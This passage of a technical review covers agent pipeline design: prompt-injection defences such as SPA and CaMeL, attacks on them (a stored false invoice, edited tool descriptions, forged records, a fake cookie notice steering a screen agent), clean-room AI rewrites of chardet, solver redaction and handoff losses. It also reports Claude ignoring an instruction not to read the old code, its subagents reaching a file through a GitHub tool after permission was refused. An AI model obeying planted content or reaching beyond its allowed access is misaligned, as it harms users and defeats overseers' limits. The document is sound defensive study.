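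SPA also defends against attacks that take effect in a later request. An agent might store a false invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, when the user says "pay the invoice we discussed". On Tuesday, SPA shows the planner only a description of the invoice, and the invoice keeps its untrusted label. In a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

Planners still have to read the descriptions of their tools. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who can edit those descriptions can redirect a plan. SPA has a mode that hides the descriptions during planning and matches tools to the plan afterwards. In this mode, with the label checks off, SPA completed only 14.1% of tasks, mostly because the matching failed.

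### Agents that operate a screen

Planning in advance is much harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It may run into a cookie notice, a login page or a half-finished document, and it normally looks at the screen again after every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner prepares for these possibilities without seeing the screen.

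The planner writes a program with many branches. At each branch, a reader that can process images describes the screen, and a second check tests whether the description matches what the planner expected. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. The average program had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

The headline result is that the design retains "up to 57%" of a leading model's performance. This figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection. The protected system completed 62 of them (57%) when it had five attempts at each task and needed only one success, and 31 (28%) when it had a single attempt. The single-attempt figure is closer to what a user would experience, because five attempts help only if something can tell which one worked, and a later attempt can't undo a mistake such as a wrongly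 sent email.

The paper also reports a 19% improvement for a small open model, but this compares the protected system's score with up to three attempts to the model's ordinary score without protection. On one attempt, the protected system completed 51 of 339 tasks, and the model alone completed about 60. Results depended mainly on the planner model, and the planners tested date from 2025, so current models would very likely do better.

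An attacker can still influence which of the plan's branches the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". They disguised an advertisement on a web page as a cookie notice. The plan included a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies can require an email to have a trusted recipient, but they are hard to apply to clicks because a click at a given point on the screen could do almost anything. The researchers added checks that compared the screen with the page's underlying code or asked another model for a second opinion, but attacks got past both.

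### A cheaper reader lets errors through

All these designs give the untrusted text to a separate reader, so the quality of that reader matters. DeepMind's researchers suggested that CaMeL's reader could be a smaller model, since extracting a value is easier than writing a plan. A small model is cheaper and may run on the user's device, which helps with privacy. However, a study from November 2026 gives a reason for caution.

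Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, asked coding agents 180 questions about invented facts. The folder of files for answering them always contained the genuine record, along with forged records supporting a wrong answer. A careful reader could spot the forgeries. In some runs, a strong model searched the files itself. In others, it had to send a cheaper model to search and rely on that model's report. The table gives the number of questions, out of 180, on which the system adopted the forged answer.

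| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Cheaper model alone | Strong model sends cheaper one | Strong model sends an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forged note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forged files | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one forged note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did almost no harm when the second model was as strong as the first, so the errors arose mainly because the cheaper model that read the files was weaker. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since with several forged files the combined system made far fewer errors than the cheaper model alone, though far more than the strong model alone.

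The cheaper model's reports often left out evidence that the strong model would have used. When the strong model read the several forged files itself, it noted their missing provenance in all 180 runs, but the cheaper model's reports mentioned the problem in only 96. The strong model still adopted the forged answer in 21 of those 96 runs.

The experiment forced the strong model to delegate, but in ordinary use it could open the file and check. Even then, it might miss a forgery. Wang and Mannby also report forgeries that the strong models failed to catch on their own, including a forged correction that fooled the strong model in Codex on 172 of the 180 questions. Instructions addressed openly to the agent failed everywhere they tried them, but a false record worked. Separating the planner from the text does least to stop that kind of attack.

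In a test of 40 questions, the system adopted the forged answer 15 times by default and once when a checking step was warned that the files might be unreliable. Requiring the cheaper model to quote the original record reduced the errors to three.

The most reliable remedy in the study was for the strong model to read the files itself. In a dual-model design, the planner can't do that without exposing itself to injection, but a builder can use an equally strong model, without tools, as the reader. This costs more and may send the text to an outside provider. The stronger reader is worth paying for with Harrow's quote, which contains none of the employee's secrets and comes from somebody with a reason to mislead. A small local model is better for the personnel page, which is private and which no supplier can edit.

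## Separating the agent that reads source code from the agent that writes the replacement

Long before AI agents existed, software companies separated the people who read a program's source code from the people who wrote its replacement. Copyright protects a program's code but not the idea behind it, so a competitor may build a program that does the same job if it doesn't copy the code. Separating readers from writers, known as *clean-room development*, gives the competitor proof that it didn't copy. The best-known example, cited in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026), is Compaq's 1982 reimplementation of the BIOS, the start-up software in IBM's personal computer.

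The law firm Reed Smith describes the process as the work of two teams. The "dirty team" studies the old program and writes a specification of what it does. The "clean team", whose members have never seen the code, builds the new program from the specification. The specification is the handoff message, and the company withholds everything else about the old program from the clean team.

The teams may share expected behaviour, such as which output should follow from which input, but not code or advice on how to write it. The licensing lawyer Heather Meeker, in *AI Could Be Your Next Team for Clean Room Development*, also applies this rule to repairs. If a copy of a calendar program leaves out 29 February 2028, the first team may confirm that the date should appear, but it may not suggest a fix, because the fix might be the one in the original code.

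Similar code can come from copying or from two people solving the same problem. The company keeps the messages because a complete record of what the writers received helps show which happened. H. Peter Anvin (2026), in *LLM based rewrites*, a post to the Linux kernel mailing list, requires that every communication between the teams be open to audit. The record helps only against a copyright claim, because a clean-room program can still infringe a patent or misuse a trade secret, as Reed Smith points out.

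### The chardet rewrite

Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by porting code from Mozilla, and released it under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0 under the much looser MIT licence. Anthropic's Claude had written this version in five days.

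Blanchard wanted to make chardet faster and more accurate, and to remove the licence that had kept it out of Python's standard library. He gave Claude a list of requirements and an empty repository, and told it not to look at the existing chardet code or use any code under the LGPL or GPL. He later published the session transcripts and a log of each time Claude came into contact with the old code.

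| Date | What happened | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | A subagent tried twice to list the old project's files, and Blanchard refused permission | Claude |
| 25 February | Claude read a file that sorts encodings by era | Blanchard |
| 25 February | Claude read two files on preparing training data | Blanchard |
| 26 February | Claude read the opening file of two old versions to find out how to call them | Claude, during a speed comparison Blanchard had requested |
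| 27 February | Subagents read all of `universaldetector.py`, about 567 lines | Claude |

The last entry is the most serious. Blanchard had written most of that file himself, and Claude had finished the new detection engine two days earlier. But the file also contained design patterns from Mozilla's code, and he calls the incident "exactly the kind of exposure I was trying to avoid". According to the log, Claude never opened the old files that handle the core detection.

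Claude did not follow the instruction not to look at the old code, but refused permissions kept it away, as did moving the empty repository out of the folder that also held the old project. The subagents got `universaldetector.py` through a tool connected to GitHub, which hosts the code. Real separation requires giving the writer no tool that can reach the original.

Blanchard never claimed a strict clean room, and he calls his process "an approximation, not the real thing". His own role arguably departed further from one than Claude's reading did. He had worked on chardet for more than a decade, and he wrote the requirements and then reviewed and revised every part of the result. Meeker's rules bar anyone who knows the old code from helping to repair the new code.

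Pilgrim objected within days, under the heading "No right to relicense this project". Willison quotes him as arguing that the claim of a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

### What the similarity scores can prove

Blanchard bases his defence mainly on the finished code. He ran JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names, on successive versions of chardet. Between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, the average similarity was 0.04% and the maximum was 1.30%. JPlag found only three trivial matches, such as the standard lines for importing other code. Most earlier pairs of releases scored above 80%.

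The exceptions among the earlier releases are a reason to be careful with these scores. From 5.2.0 to 6.0.0 the average was only 3.3%, although the detection code was unchanged and Blanchard regards 6.0.0 as a derivative of the older versions. The average dropped because he added a lot of other code, while the maximum stayed at 80%. The maximum is therefore the better score to check first when using such a tool to test independence, but even it fell to 44% between 2.3.0 and 3.0.0, a release that tidied up names and added a few features.

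A second tool, Copydetect, compared the code file by file and found 10% similarity between `universaldetector.py` and its replacement, including a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard argues that any programmer would arrive at that table from published standards. That may be true, but according to his log, the subagents took a table of encoding names from this same file. Claude therefore probably didn't work the table out independently, and an outsider couldn't have known that without the log.

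He also searched the project's history for lines by Pilgrim and found none in version 7.0.0. This rules out pasted code but is little evidence of whether the design was borrowed. The search attributed all 3,931 lines to Blanchard, although Blanchard typed almost none of them.

Low similarity can also result from deliberate disguise. In *The relicensing of chardet*, Jonathan Corbet (2026) points out that a Lisp translation of chardet would score very low, yet most people would still call it derived from the original. In November, Asahi Linux, a project to run Linux on Apple's computers, reported that people had used language models to rewrite its code and hide where it came from (*Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL*, Slashdot, 2026). The project is moving all its code to the stricter GPL in response.

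### What the writer already knows from training

Even if the repository had been perfectly sealed, Claude could still have drawn on chardet's source code, because that code is in its training data, as Blanchard acknowledges. Withholding a file from a model's context doesn't remove what the model learned from that file in training.

The notation from the first section shows where the guarantee fails. Let K be the old code, S the specification and W the new code. If the writers know nothing about K except what S contains, then

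I(K;W|S) = 0.

Once the specification is known, the new code reveals nothing more about the old. Now let θ be the trained parameters of a model that writes W from S without any other access to K. The data processing inequality gives only

I(K;W|S) ≤ I(K;θ|S).

The builder model may remember a lot about the old code that isn't in the specification, and neither its prompts nor the separation between stages reduces what it remembers. Telling the model not to use the old code may make it draw on that memory less, but nobody can check this by reading the messages passed between stages.

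Blanchard tested how much Claude remembered about chardet by asking it to describe chardet without any files or web searches. Claude explained the two tables used to check whether a byte sequence is valid and traced an example through them. But it left out several components, got one formula wrong and invented names for three states that have only numbers in the real code.

He concludes that Claude knew the architecture thoroughly but had no reliable copy of the code. This makes word-for-word copying less likely, but it is less reassuring about structure, which Claude remembered well and which copyright can also protect. His better evidence is that version 7.0.0 has a different structure. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score, while the new one passes text through 12 steps in order.

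Meeker thinks training exposure matters little, because a model trained on enough code shouldn't repeat any one source and is unlikely to focus on the target program. This seems reasonable for an obscure library, but chardet has more than 130 million downloads a month, and Claude could describe its internals from memory. She also notes that proprietary code is mostly absent from models' training data, so using an AI writer is safer when the target program is proprietary than when it is open source.

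### Malus and rewrites for sale

Malus offers to do this for any open-source package. Dylan Ayrey, who founded a software company, and Mike Nolan, a software architect at the United Nations, presented it at the open-source conference FOSDEM. According to Plagiarism Today's *Cleanroom as a Service* (2026), they say that one group of bots reads a package's public documentation and writes a specification, and a second group writes the code from that specification. Futurism's *Clean Room as a Service* quotes the website's offer of "liberation from open source license obligations".

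Malus's site is satire, and *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source into the Public Domain* describes it as a mock website for a fake service. But 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* reports that Malus works and that a real company takes money for the rewrites. *Can AI legally clone open source*, by patent attorneys at Marks & Clerk, sets out the legal argument for such rewrites, which requires that the second model receive none of the original source code. Malus can keep that code out of the model's context but not out of its training data, and open-source packages are the programs a coding model is most likely to have been trained on.

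AI rewrites now extend to closed-source programs. According to Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026), the developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to build what he calls clean-room replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. These early versions reproduce only part of the originals. Because Adobe's source code isn't public, it is less of a concern that the model saw the code in training, but copying a familiar interface may create separate legal problems.

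### The legal positions

Those who think the chardet rewrite is lawful judge it by the resulting code. American courts can use a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) to decide whether one program copies another's structure. The court sets aside ideas, standard idioms and anything the problem requires, and compares what remains. Blanchard argues that nothing protectable remains. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to stay under the LGPL, because nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in it. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks he is probably right.

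On this view, a clean room is useful evidence, but the law doesn't require one. Blanchard cites *Sony v. Connectix*, in which Connectix copied Sony's BIOS during development and still won because its final product contained no infringing material. Anvin says the chardet rewrite is "most definitely *not* clean room", but accepts that other kinds of rewrite can be lawful.

Pilgrim argues that exposure to the old code makes the new code a modified version of it, however different it looks. Corbet takes no side on the law, but his Lisp example supports part of this argument, and so does the presence of chardet in Claude's training data. On the published evidence, Fontana's view looks stronger for chardet, because the new program works differently and nobody has identified a protected part of the old code that survives in it. Pilgrim's objection would be stronger against a rewrite that kept the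 old structure and changed only the wording.

Meeker describes the AI as a "neutral actor" between the person who writes the specification and the person who reimplements the program. This overstates the neutrality of a model that has read the original. She also discusses the name, since releasing an "independent" program as the next version of chardet invites confusion. That is normally a trademark question, separate from whether the code is a copy.

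The chardet dispute has led to no known ruling or settlement. The closest decision since then is *Doe v. GitHub*, from the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit on 16 September 2026. Anonymous programmers had sued over AI coding tools that could produce code like theirs without their names or licence terms. The court held that the programmers had to allege that somebody removed or altered this information on a copy of their existing work, and that showing it was missing from similar code was not enough. CCIA, a trade group, had filed a brief supporting GitHub. Its *Doe v. Github* (2026) welcomes the ruling but concedes that AI-generated code can still infringe and that similarity can still count as evidence of removal.

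The ruling leaves the training question open. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers had not sufficiently notified the court that they wanted to pursue a theory about AI inputs. The distinction between omitting a licence notice and removing one is still useful to pipeline builders. A writing agent that never receives the old file has no licence notice to remove, but a stage that deletes the notice from a source file and passes on the rest comes much closer to what the statute forbids.

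Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over Westlaw's content. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in AI lawsuits to test its reasoning soon.

### Removing the answers from a game's source code

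A specification always loses something, as the next section explains, and some tasks need the source itself. For those tasks, the pipeline must let the code through and remove only the parts that give away the answer. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) did this with language models that read the source code of puzzle games and wrote players for them, either as ordinary programs or as small neural networks. Lehmann hid the code that solves the levels, along with about half of the levels, which were reserved for scoring.

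The main test used 20 families of unpublished games. This is the most dependable way to guard against memorization, because a model can't have memorized code that wasn't in its training data. Lehmann also used 25 public games but reported those results separately, since the models might have been trained on them.

The redaction of the private games had five steps:

1. Replace the code of other games in the same file with a short note.
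2. Put placeholders where the reserved levels were, and delete solvers along with any code that only they use.
3. Replace or drop values that came from a solver.
4. Delete comments inside the level data.
5. Delete everything the game itself never runs.

The third step deals with inference, which some of the privacy filters also failed to prevent. Some games listed both a move budget for each level and the slack in that budget. If the budget is 30 moves and the slack is 6, the shortest solution takes 24. Neither number is enough to work this out alone, so Lehmann kept the budget and dropped the slack.

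Lehmann then checked that the redacted games still worked. On the levels the models could see, each game had to match the original frame for frame, over 525,000 steps in all. Each game also had to produce an error when a reserved level was requested. The frame comparison can't detect a leak, because a game with its solver still in the file plays exactly like the original.

An automatic scan therefore looked for suspicious content, and two agents reviewed ten families each. They found leaks or broken code in 18 of the 20. The redaction had left some solvers in place because other code called them, and in one family it had removed core rules of the game. The public games went through a different process, with a reviewed configuration for each game, but separate agents that read the results in full still found ten more leaks. Lehmann corrected the leaks that the reviewers found. But in the public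 games, a reader can still infer some move budgets for reserved levels, because the rules that reveal them also apply to levels the models may see.

The reviewers were more likely than the redaction program to catch leaks because they could understand the code and recognize a solver even if its name didn't identify it as one. They may still have missed some, and nobody knows how many leaks remain. In a small test on six families, Lehmann deliberately left the solvers in. Three models that wrote neural networks scored within the range of their runs without the solvers, so a missed solver would probably not have changed those results much. A leaked table of answers for the reserved levels could have distorted the results more, but the test did not include one.

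## Writing the message between stages so that the task can still be solved

A handoff message usually loses something even when nothing is withheld on purpose. The stage that writes it has to predict what the next stage will need, and the answer may depend on a detail that looked minor. *AgentAsk* (2025) sorts the handoff errors in 824 annotated cases into four types. Corrupted intermediate results made up 36.8%, missing content 29.1%, ambiguous references 27.3%, and tasks that didn't suit the receiving agent 6.8%.

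Those errors are visible, but a handoff can also reduce accuracy when every word of the message is true. Suppose a warehouse holds 12 cartons, with twice as many large ones as small ones. If the first stage passes on "2; 12; find the number of large cartons", the next stage can't tell whether there are twice as many large cartons as small ones, which makes the answer 8, or two more, which makes it 7.

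### The cost of losing sight of the problem

Bu and colleagues measured this cost on 21 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 1 to 24 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM-Hard and MATH-500, with 200 problems per condition. In the strict version of each pipeline, every stage after the first read only the previous stage's message. In the other version, every stage also received the original problem above that message, which they call *re-grounding*. The model, the stages, their instructions and the limit on output length were the same in both. The measure is

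loss = accuracy with re-grounding − accuracy without it.

The largest loss in the main tests was 40.5 points, for gemma-3-12B in a four-stage pipeline on MATH-500. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by that model and by the three newest models in the study.

| Model | Strict pipeline | Re-grounded pipeline | Loss | One direct call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 79.5 |
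| gemma-4-12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 37.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 22.5 | 81.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 | 71.0 |

Splitting the work lowered gemma-3-12B's score by 64.5 points, and re-grounding recovered 63% of that loss. That is also the median recovery across all comparisons in which a single call clearly beat the strict pipeline. Even when every stage could see the problem, this four-stage design beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. A builder who cares only about accuracy on problems like these is better off not splitting them. The wording of the message matters more when the stages must be separate for privacy or security.

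Re-grounding also lengthens the prompt, which might change the answers by itself. Bu and colleagues tested this on GSM-Hard with a placebo that kept the problem's layout and word count but replaced all of its words, or all but one, with blanks. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as real re-grounding, and accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points on the three models tested. The benefit therefore comes from the problem's content. They did not run the placebo on MATH-500, where the largest losses occurred, or let the strict pipeline use the extra tokens for something else, such as a second attempt.

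Showing half of the words recovered almost none of the loss, though Bu and colleagues had predicted at least 30%. Showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. The poor result with half of the words isn't surprising in hindsight, since a word problem with every second word missing is rarely solvable.

### Asking for the relationships

The instruction to the first stage made a large difference. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues varied what this stage had to pass on and whether it wrote prose or a list. These are gemma-3-12B's losses on MATH-500, in points:

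| What the first stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| The numerical quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| The same, plus "every relationship stated between them" | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Those five words cut the loss for a list from 36.5 points to 7.0. The loss fell for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. In the carton problem, those words would have made the first stage write "large = 2 × small".

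Gemma-3-12B is an extreme case. Over the nine models, keeping the relationships was worth about 6 points on average and writing prose about 5. The phrase "numerical quantities" probably did some of the damage too, because it suits many algebra and geometry problems badly. When Bu and colleagues took the mathematical vocabulary out of this pipeline's instructions, the loss fell by between 11.5 and 35 points on the seven models that had one. (The same change did not help in a four-stage pipeline.)

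The advice also applies to ordinary work. If Harrow's quote has a minimum order, a stage that summarises it should pass on "€0.41 each, but only for orders above 10,000", because the price alone would mislead anyone who later orders 5,000 cartons.

### Re-grounding after the loss

Sometimes a builder can show the original task to only one later stage. An early stage is the natural choice, since every stage after it builds on its output. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline in which the first handoff restated the whole problem and the second condensed it to a list. They showed the original task to either the stage that wrote the list or the stage that read it.

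Re-grounding the reader worked better than re-grounding the writer on all seven models and both benchmarks. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the reader recovered 23.5 points, nearly all of the 25.0 recovered by re-grounding every stage, while re-grounding the writer lowered the score by 2.5 points. On MATH-500, re-grounding the writer did slightly worse than no repair on all seven models. The writer already had a full restatement of the problem and still had to fit it into the same list, so seeing the problem again couldn't help it pass on more information.

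Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the instructions alone which stage would lose accuracy. They reasoned that a stage told to output only an arithmetic expression would, because it can't work out what is missing, while a stage told to reason step by step would not. They wrote down this prediction before running two new pipelines. In one, both kinds of stage received the same kind of condensed list. The table shows how many points each stage gained when it alone saw the problem again.

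| Model | Stage that only writes expressions | Stage that reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| gemma-3-12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The stages came out in the reverse of the predicted order on every model. Four of the sealed predictions could distinguish this rule from a simpler one. Three of them failed, and Bu and colleagues could not score the fourth. The stage that reasoned also solved the problem, so perhaps it had the most use for the original text, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the stage's instructions. A builder therefore has to re-ground one stage at a time and measure the result, since reading the prompts isn't a reliable way to find the stage that needs help.

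### Recovering from an early mistake

The messages so far have been incomplete but true. A companion study, *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first stage's output and ran four models on 120 GSM-Hard problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Strict, no error | Strict, planted error | Re-grounded, planted error | One direct call |
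|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.8 | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 81.7 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3 | 19.2 | 58.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 51.7 |

With Qwen3-14B, re-grounding more than made up for the planted error because it also repaired ordinary losses unrelated to that error. The Llama row mostly reflects repair of these ordinary losses, since the strict pipeline did so badly with that model that the planted error had no detectable effect.

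Most of the recovery came from re-grounding only the stage that received the false message. For Qwen3-14B, this added about 60 tokens to a pipeline that used 918 per problem. Re-grounding the next two stages as well did not clearly make the pipeline more robust to the error.

Many builders would instead add a reviewer to check the messages. Bu and colleagues tested such an inspector agent with and without access to the original problem, and accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with access. The inspector without access didn't change the outcome of any problem on the two Qwen models. In pipelines with no planted error, it lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama. These tests were exploratory, but the differences are very large.

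Passing along everything the earlier stages wrote is a poor substitute, because that history contains the error. Adding it to a re-grounded pipeline made no detectable difference on three models and lowered Llama's score by 7.5 points. Phi-4 did better when neutral filler of the same length replaced the false message.

### Format and content

Early work showed that repeated rewriting can corrupt facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts from English into another language and back 100 times. One news item described a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell on a car worth £50,000. In the version produced after ten rounds through Thai, a bus had been fined. After 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. Translating through French did much less damage, and stricter instructions helped.

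Copying a message faithfully is easier. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed briefs of 12 invented facts, such as a task's owner and its deadline, through six relays in each of five formats. The same strong model then answered questions from each message. When DeepSeek-v4-flash relayed the messages, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs in every format. Plain prose preserved all the facts when the model was told to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word, and it used 143 tokens per message. JSON, a format with named fields, preserved 99.8% and used 194 tokens.

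The format mattered much more when a model with 1.5 billion parameters relayed the message. Prose with the precision instruction kept 96.2% of the facts at the first handoff and 81.7% at the sixth. JSON kept 80.0% at the first handoff, because the small model struggled to fill in the fields, but lost less than 5 more points by the sixth, when prose was still ahead. A longer chain of weak models might favour JSON, though Zeng did not test one. A strong model could also write the JSON once for weaker ones to relay.

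No format reliably corrected mistakes. Zeng changed one person's name after the third handoff, and the wrong name was still there after the sixth in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The change did no detectable harm to the other 11 facts. A fixed format therefore limits the spread of an error but doesn't remove it. The same is true for restrictions, which can also keep their wording but no longer be treated as binding.

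Most useful stages have to decide what to leave out of the message they pass on. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, compared five kinds of message: the sender's whole output, a naturally short answer, the conclusion alone, a brief summary, and the bare work product, such as a plan. None was best in every setting. The conclusion alone worked fairly well in a fixed pipeline, where each stage's role makes clear what to do with it. It did badly when two agents each held half of the evidence, because neither could see the evidence behind the other's conclusion.

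They propose a record with three fields, for what the sender did, what evidence supports it, and what result the next agent should use. In the carton case it might read:

- **Action:** compared two quotes for 20,000 cartons.
- **State:** Harrow €0.41 each for orders above 10,000, Delmar €0.44, both from the suppliers' own emails. Legal has not approved any contact.
- **Result:** Harrow is €600 cheaper.

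On questions that require combining several documents, Qwen3-8B agents using such records scored 69.9 and used about 6,700 tokens per question. Agents that kept their whole free-text conversation scored 59.5 and used about 9,400. A debate between agents scored 69.6 but used twice as many tokens as the agents with records, so the clearest gain from the records is lower token use. The middle field is also a natural place to record where information came from.

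Passing on an assessment without its evidence is risky. In Fernandez's fact-checking pipeline, the last stage reads only the Evaluator's assessment of a political claim. On a sample of 500 claims spread evenly over five labels, 91% of the verdicts were "half-true" or "barely-true", although only 40% of the claims had those labels. A single agent spread its verdicts more widely. In a separate test of different instructions, the assessments of differently labelled claims were most alike when the Evaluator was told to weigh points for and against each claim. A paragraph with two points on each side reads much the same whatever the claim is.

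Fernandez also tried passing the first stage's report through unchanged. This preserved the distances between groups of claims almost exactly, but the most common verdict became "false", so keeping the texts distinct is evidently not enough to balance the verdicts. Giving the last stage the original claim along with the assessment would at least let it check the assessment against the claim.

### Stronger models and unfinished work

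Most of these tests use small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 easily solve such mathematics problems in one call. Zeng's results suggest that strong models can copy a complete brief through several stages with almost no loss. They would probably also keep the phrase "twice as many" in the message without a special instruction. The 40-point loss is therefore a poor predictor of the loss in a pipeline of flagship models. Even with small models, the loss looks smaller outside mathematics. Bu and colleagues tested two models on a task about the last letters of words and could make only four clean comparisons, but the loss was smaller in all four.

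Even a strong model can't write down what it hasn't worked out. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested six models, including gpt-6.1-sol, in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. That is enough room, because a designer's note of that length let even the weakest model reach the goal almost every time.

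All six models learned less when the agents in the chain passed on notes. After eight rounds, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four. A chain that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm by itself. Most of the loss came from writing each note from only the previous note and one new round, because a rule that can be seen only over several rounds never gets into such a note.

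When the writer could read the record of all earlier rounds, the notes of gpt-6.1-sol contained 47% of a game's rules, up from 24%, even though the next player still received only 300 characters. In the games where the loss was largest, this access recovered 70% to 82% of it, and the benefit was clearest for the stronger models. Telling the writer to record its evidence, revise the old note or keep a structured list changed little. Stronger models had the same trouble in harder games, so better models will probably still have this loss on harder tasks.

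But more history isn't always better. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through real software repairs and gave the second model either the first model's full history or only the files the first had edited. The table gives the percentage of repairs that passed the tests.

| Switch | Full history | Edited files only | Second model from the start |
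|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2 | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 60.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0 | 75.4 | 63.6 |

A weaker model's history hindered a stronger model, while a stronger model's history helped a weaker one. Sending Haiku's full history to Opus also cost $1.61 per repair, more than double the $0.72 for using Opus from the start. A strong final agent is usually better off with the original task and the finished work than with a weaker agent's history.

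The receiving model also has to use the message. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes receiving models that repeat a step even though the message correctly records it as finished. Rewriting the message wouldn't fix that, so a builder should look at the receiver's next action before deciding what to repair.

### Adding up losses over a chain

A common way to estimate the loss over many handoffs is a formula that appears in a textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. If each handoff loses a share ε of the user's intent, the share lost after k handoffs is

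1 − (1 − ε)^k.

If each handoff loses a fraction ε of the information it receives, (1 − ε)ᵏ of the original remains after k handoffs. At ε = 3%, five handoffs lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%.

The formula assumes that every handoff is equally risky, that losses at different handoffs are independent, and that lost information never comes back. Real pipelines can break all three assumptions. In Zeng's test with the strong model, simple key-value lists lost 2.7% of the facts at the first handoff and almost none afterwards. With a 2.7% loss at every handoff, the formula would predict a total loss of 15% after six.

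Trouble between agents can also be much more common than the formula predicts. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) fits the formula to 1,012 annotated logs from five multi-agent systems and estimates that 6.1% of briefs go off target. One of the systems, MetaGPT, almost always makes four handoffs, so the formula predicts trouble in 22% of its runs, but annotators found it in 63%. To fit the data, the paper has to give MetaGPT a separate failure rate of 52.5% that doesn't depend on the number of handoffs. The evidence that trouble increases with each handoff comes almost entirely from one other system, Magentic. Magentic runs that go wrong also tend to loop and so produce more handoffs, which would exaggerate the effect.

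Re-grounding breaks the third assumption, because a stage that sees the original can restore what earlier stages lost. Let L_k be the share lost after k handoffs and r the chance that a stage restores a lost item. Then

L_(k+1) = (1 − r) · L_k + ε · (1 − L_k).

When r is zero, this reduces to the textbook formula. If each re-grounded stage restored half of what was missing (a value chosen only for illustration), five handoffs with ε at 3% would lose about 5.5%, compared with 14.1% under the textbook formula, and the loss would never exceed ε/(ε + r), or 5.7%. A stage that can't see the original has an r close to zero because it can restore a lost detail only by guessing.

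### Re-grounding when something has to stay hidden

Re-grounding gives later agents whatever an earlier stage withheld. If the final agent in the supplier case receives the employee's original file, it also receives the salary and the manager's memo. A planner that receives Harrow's original email is open to prompt injection, and giving a clean-room writer the old source code breaks the clean-room separation.

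A builder can often re-ground the final agent without giving it the whole file. The employee's request, including the quantity and delivery date, contains no secret, so the final agent can receive it word for word. A redacted original can also work if the redaction removes whole items the task doesn't need, such as the salary line. Bu and colleagues' test, which blanked half of the words, shows the risk of removing parts of the task itself.

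When the task depends on the secret, an inspector with access to the full file can check the final agent's draft before it is sent. The inspector should tell the final agent only yes or no, which reveals at most one bit per draft. An explanation such as "this exceeds her pay grade" would give away part of the secret. The builder should also limit the number of drafts, since an agent that can submit 20 versions of an email can learn a good deal from the answers.

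## Passing on restrictions so that they still bind

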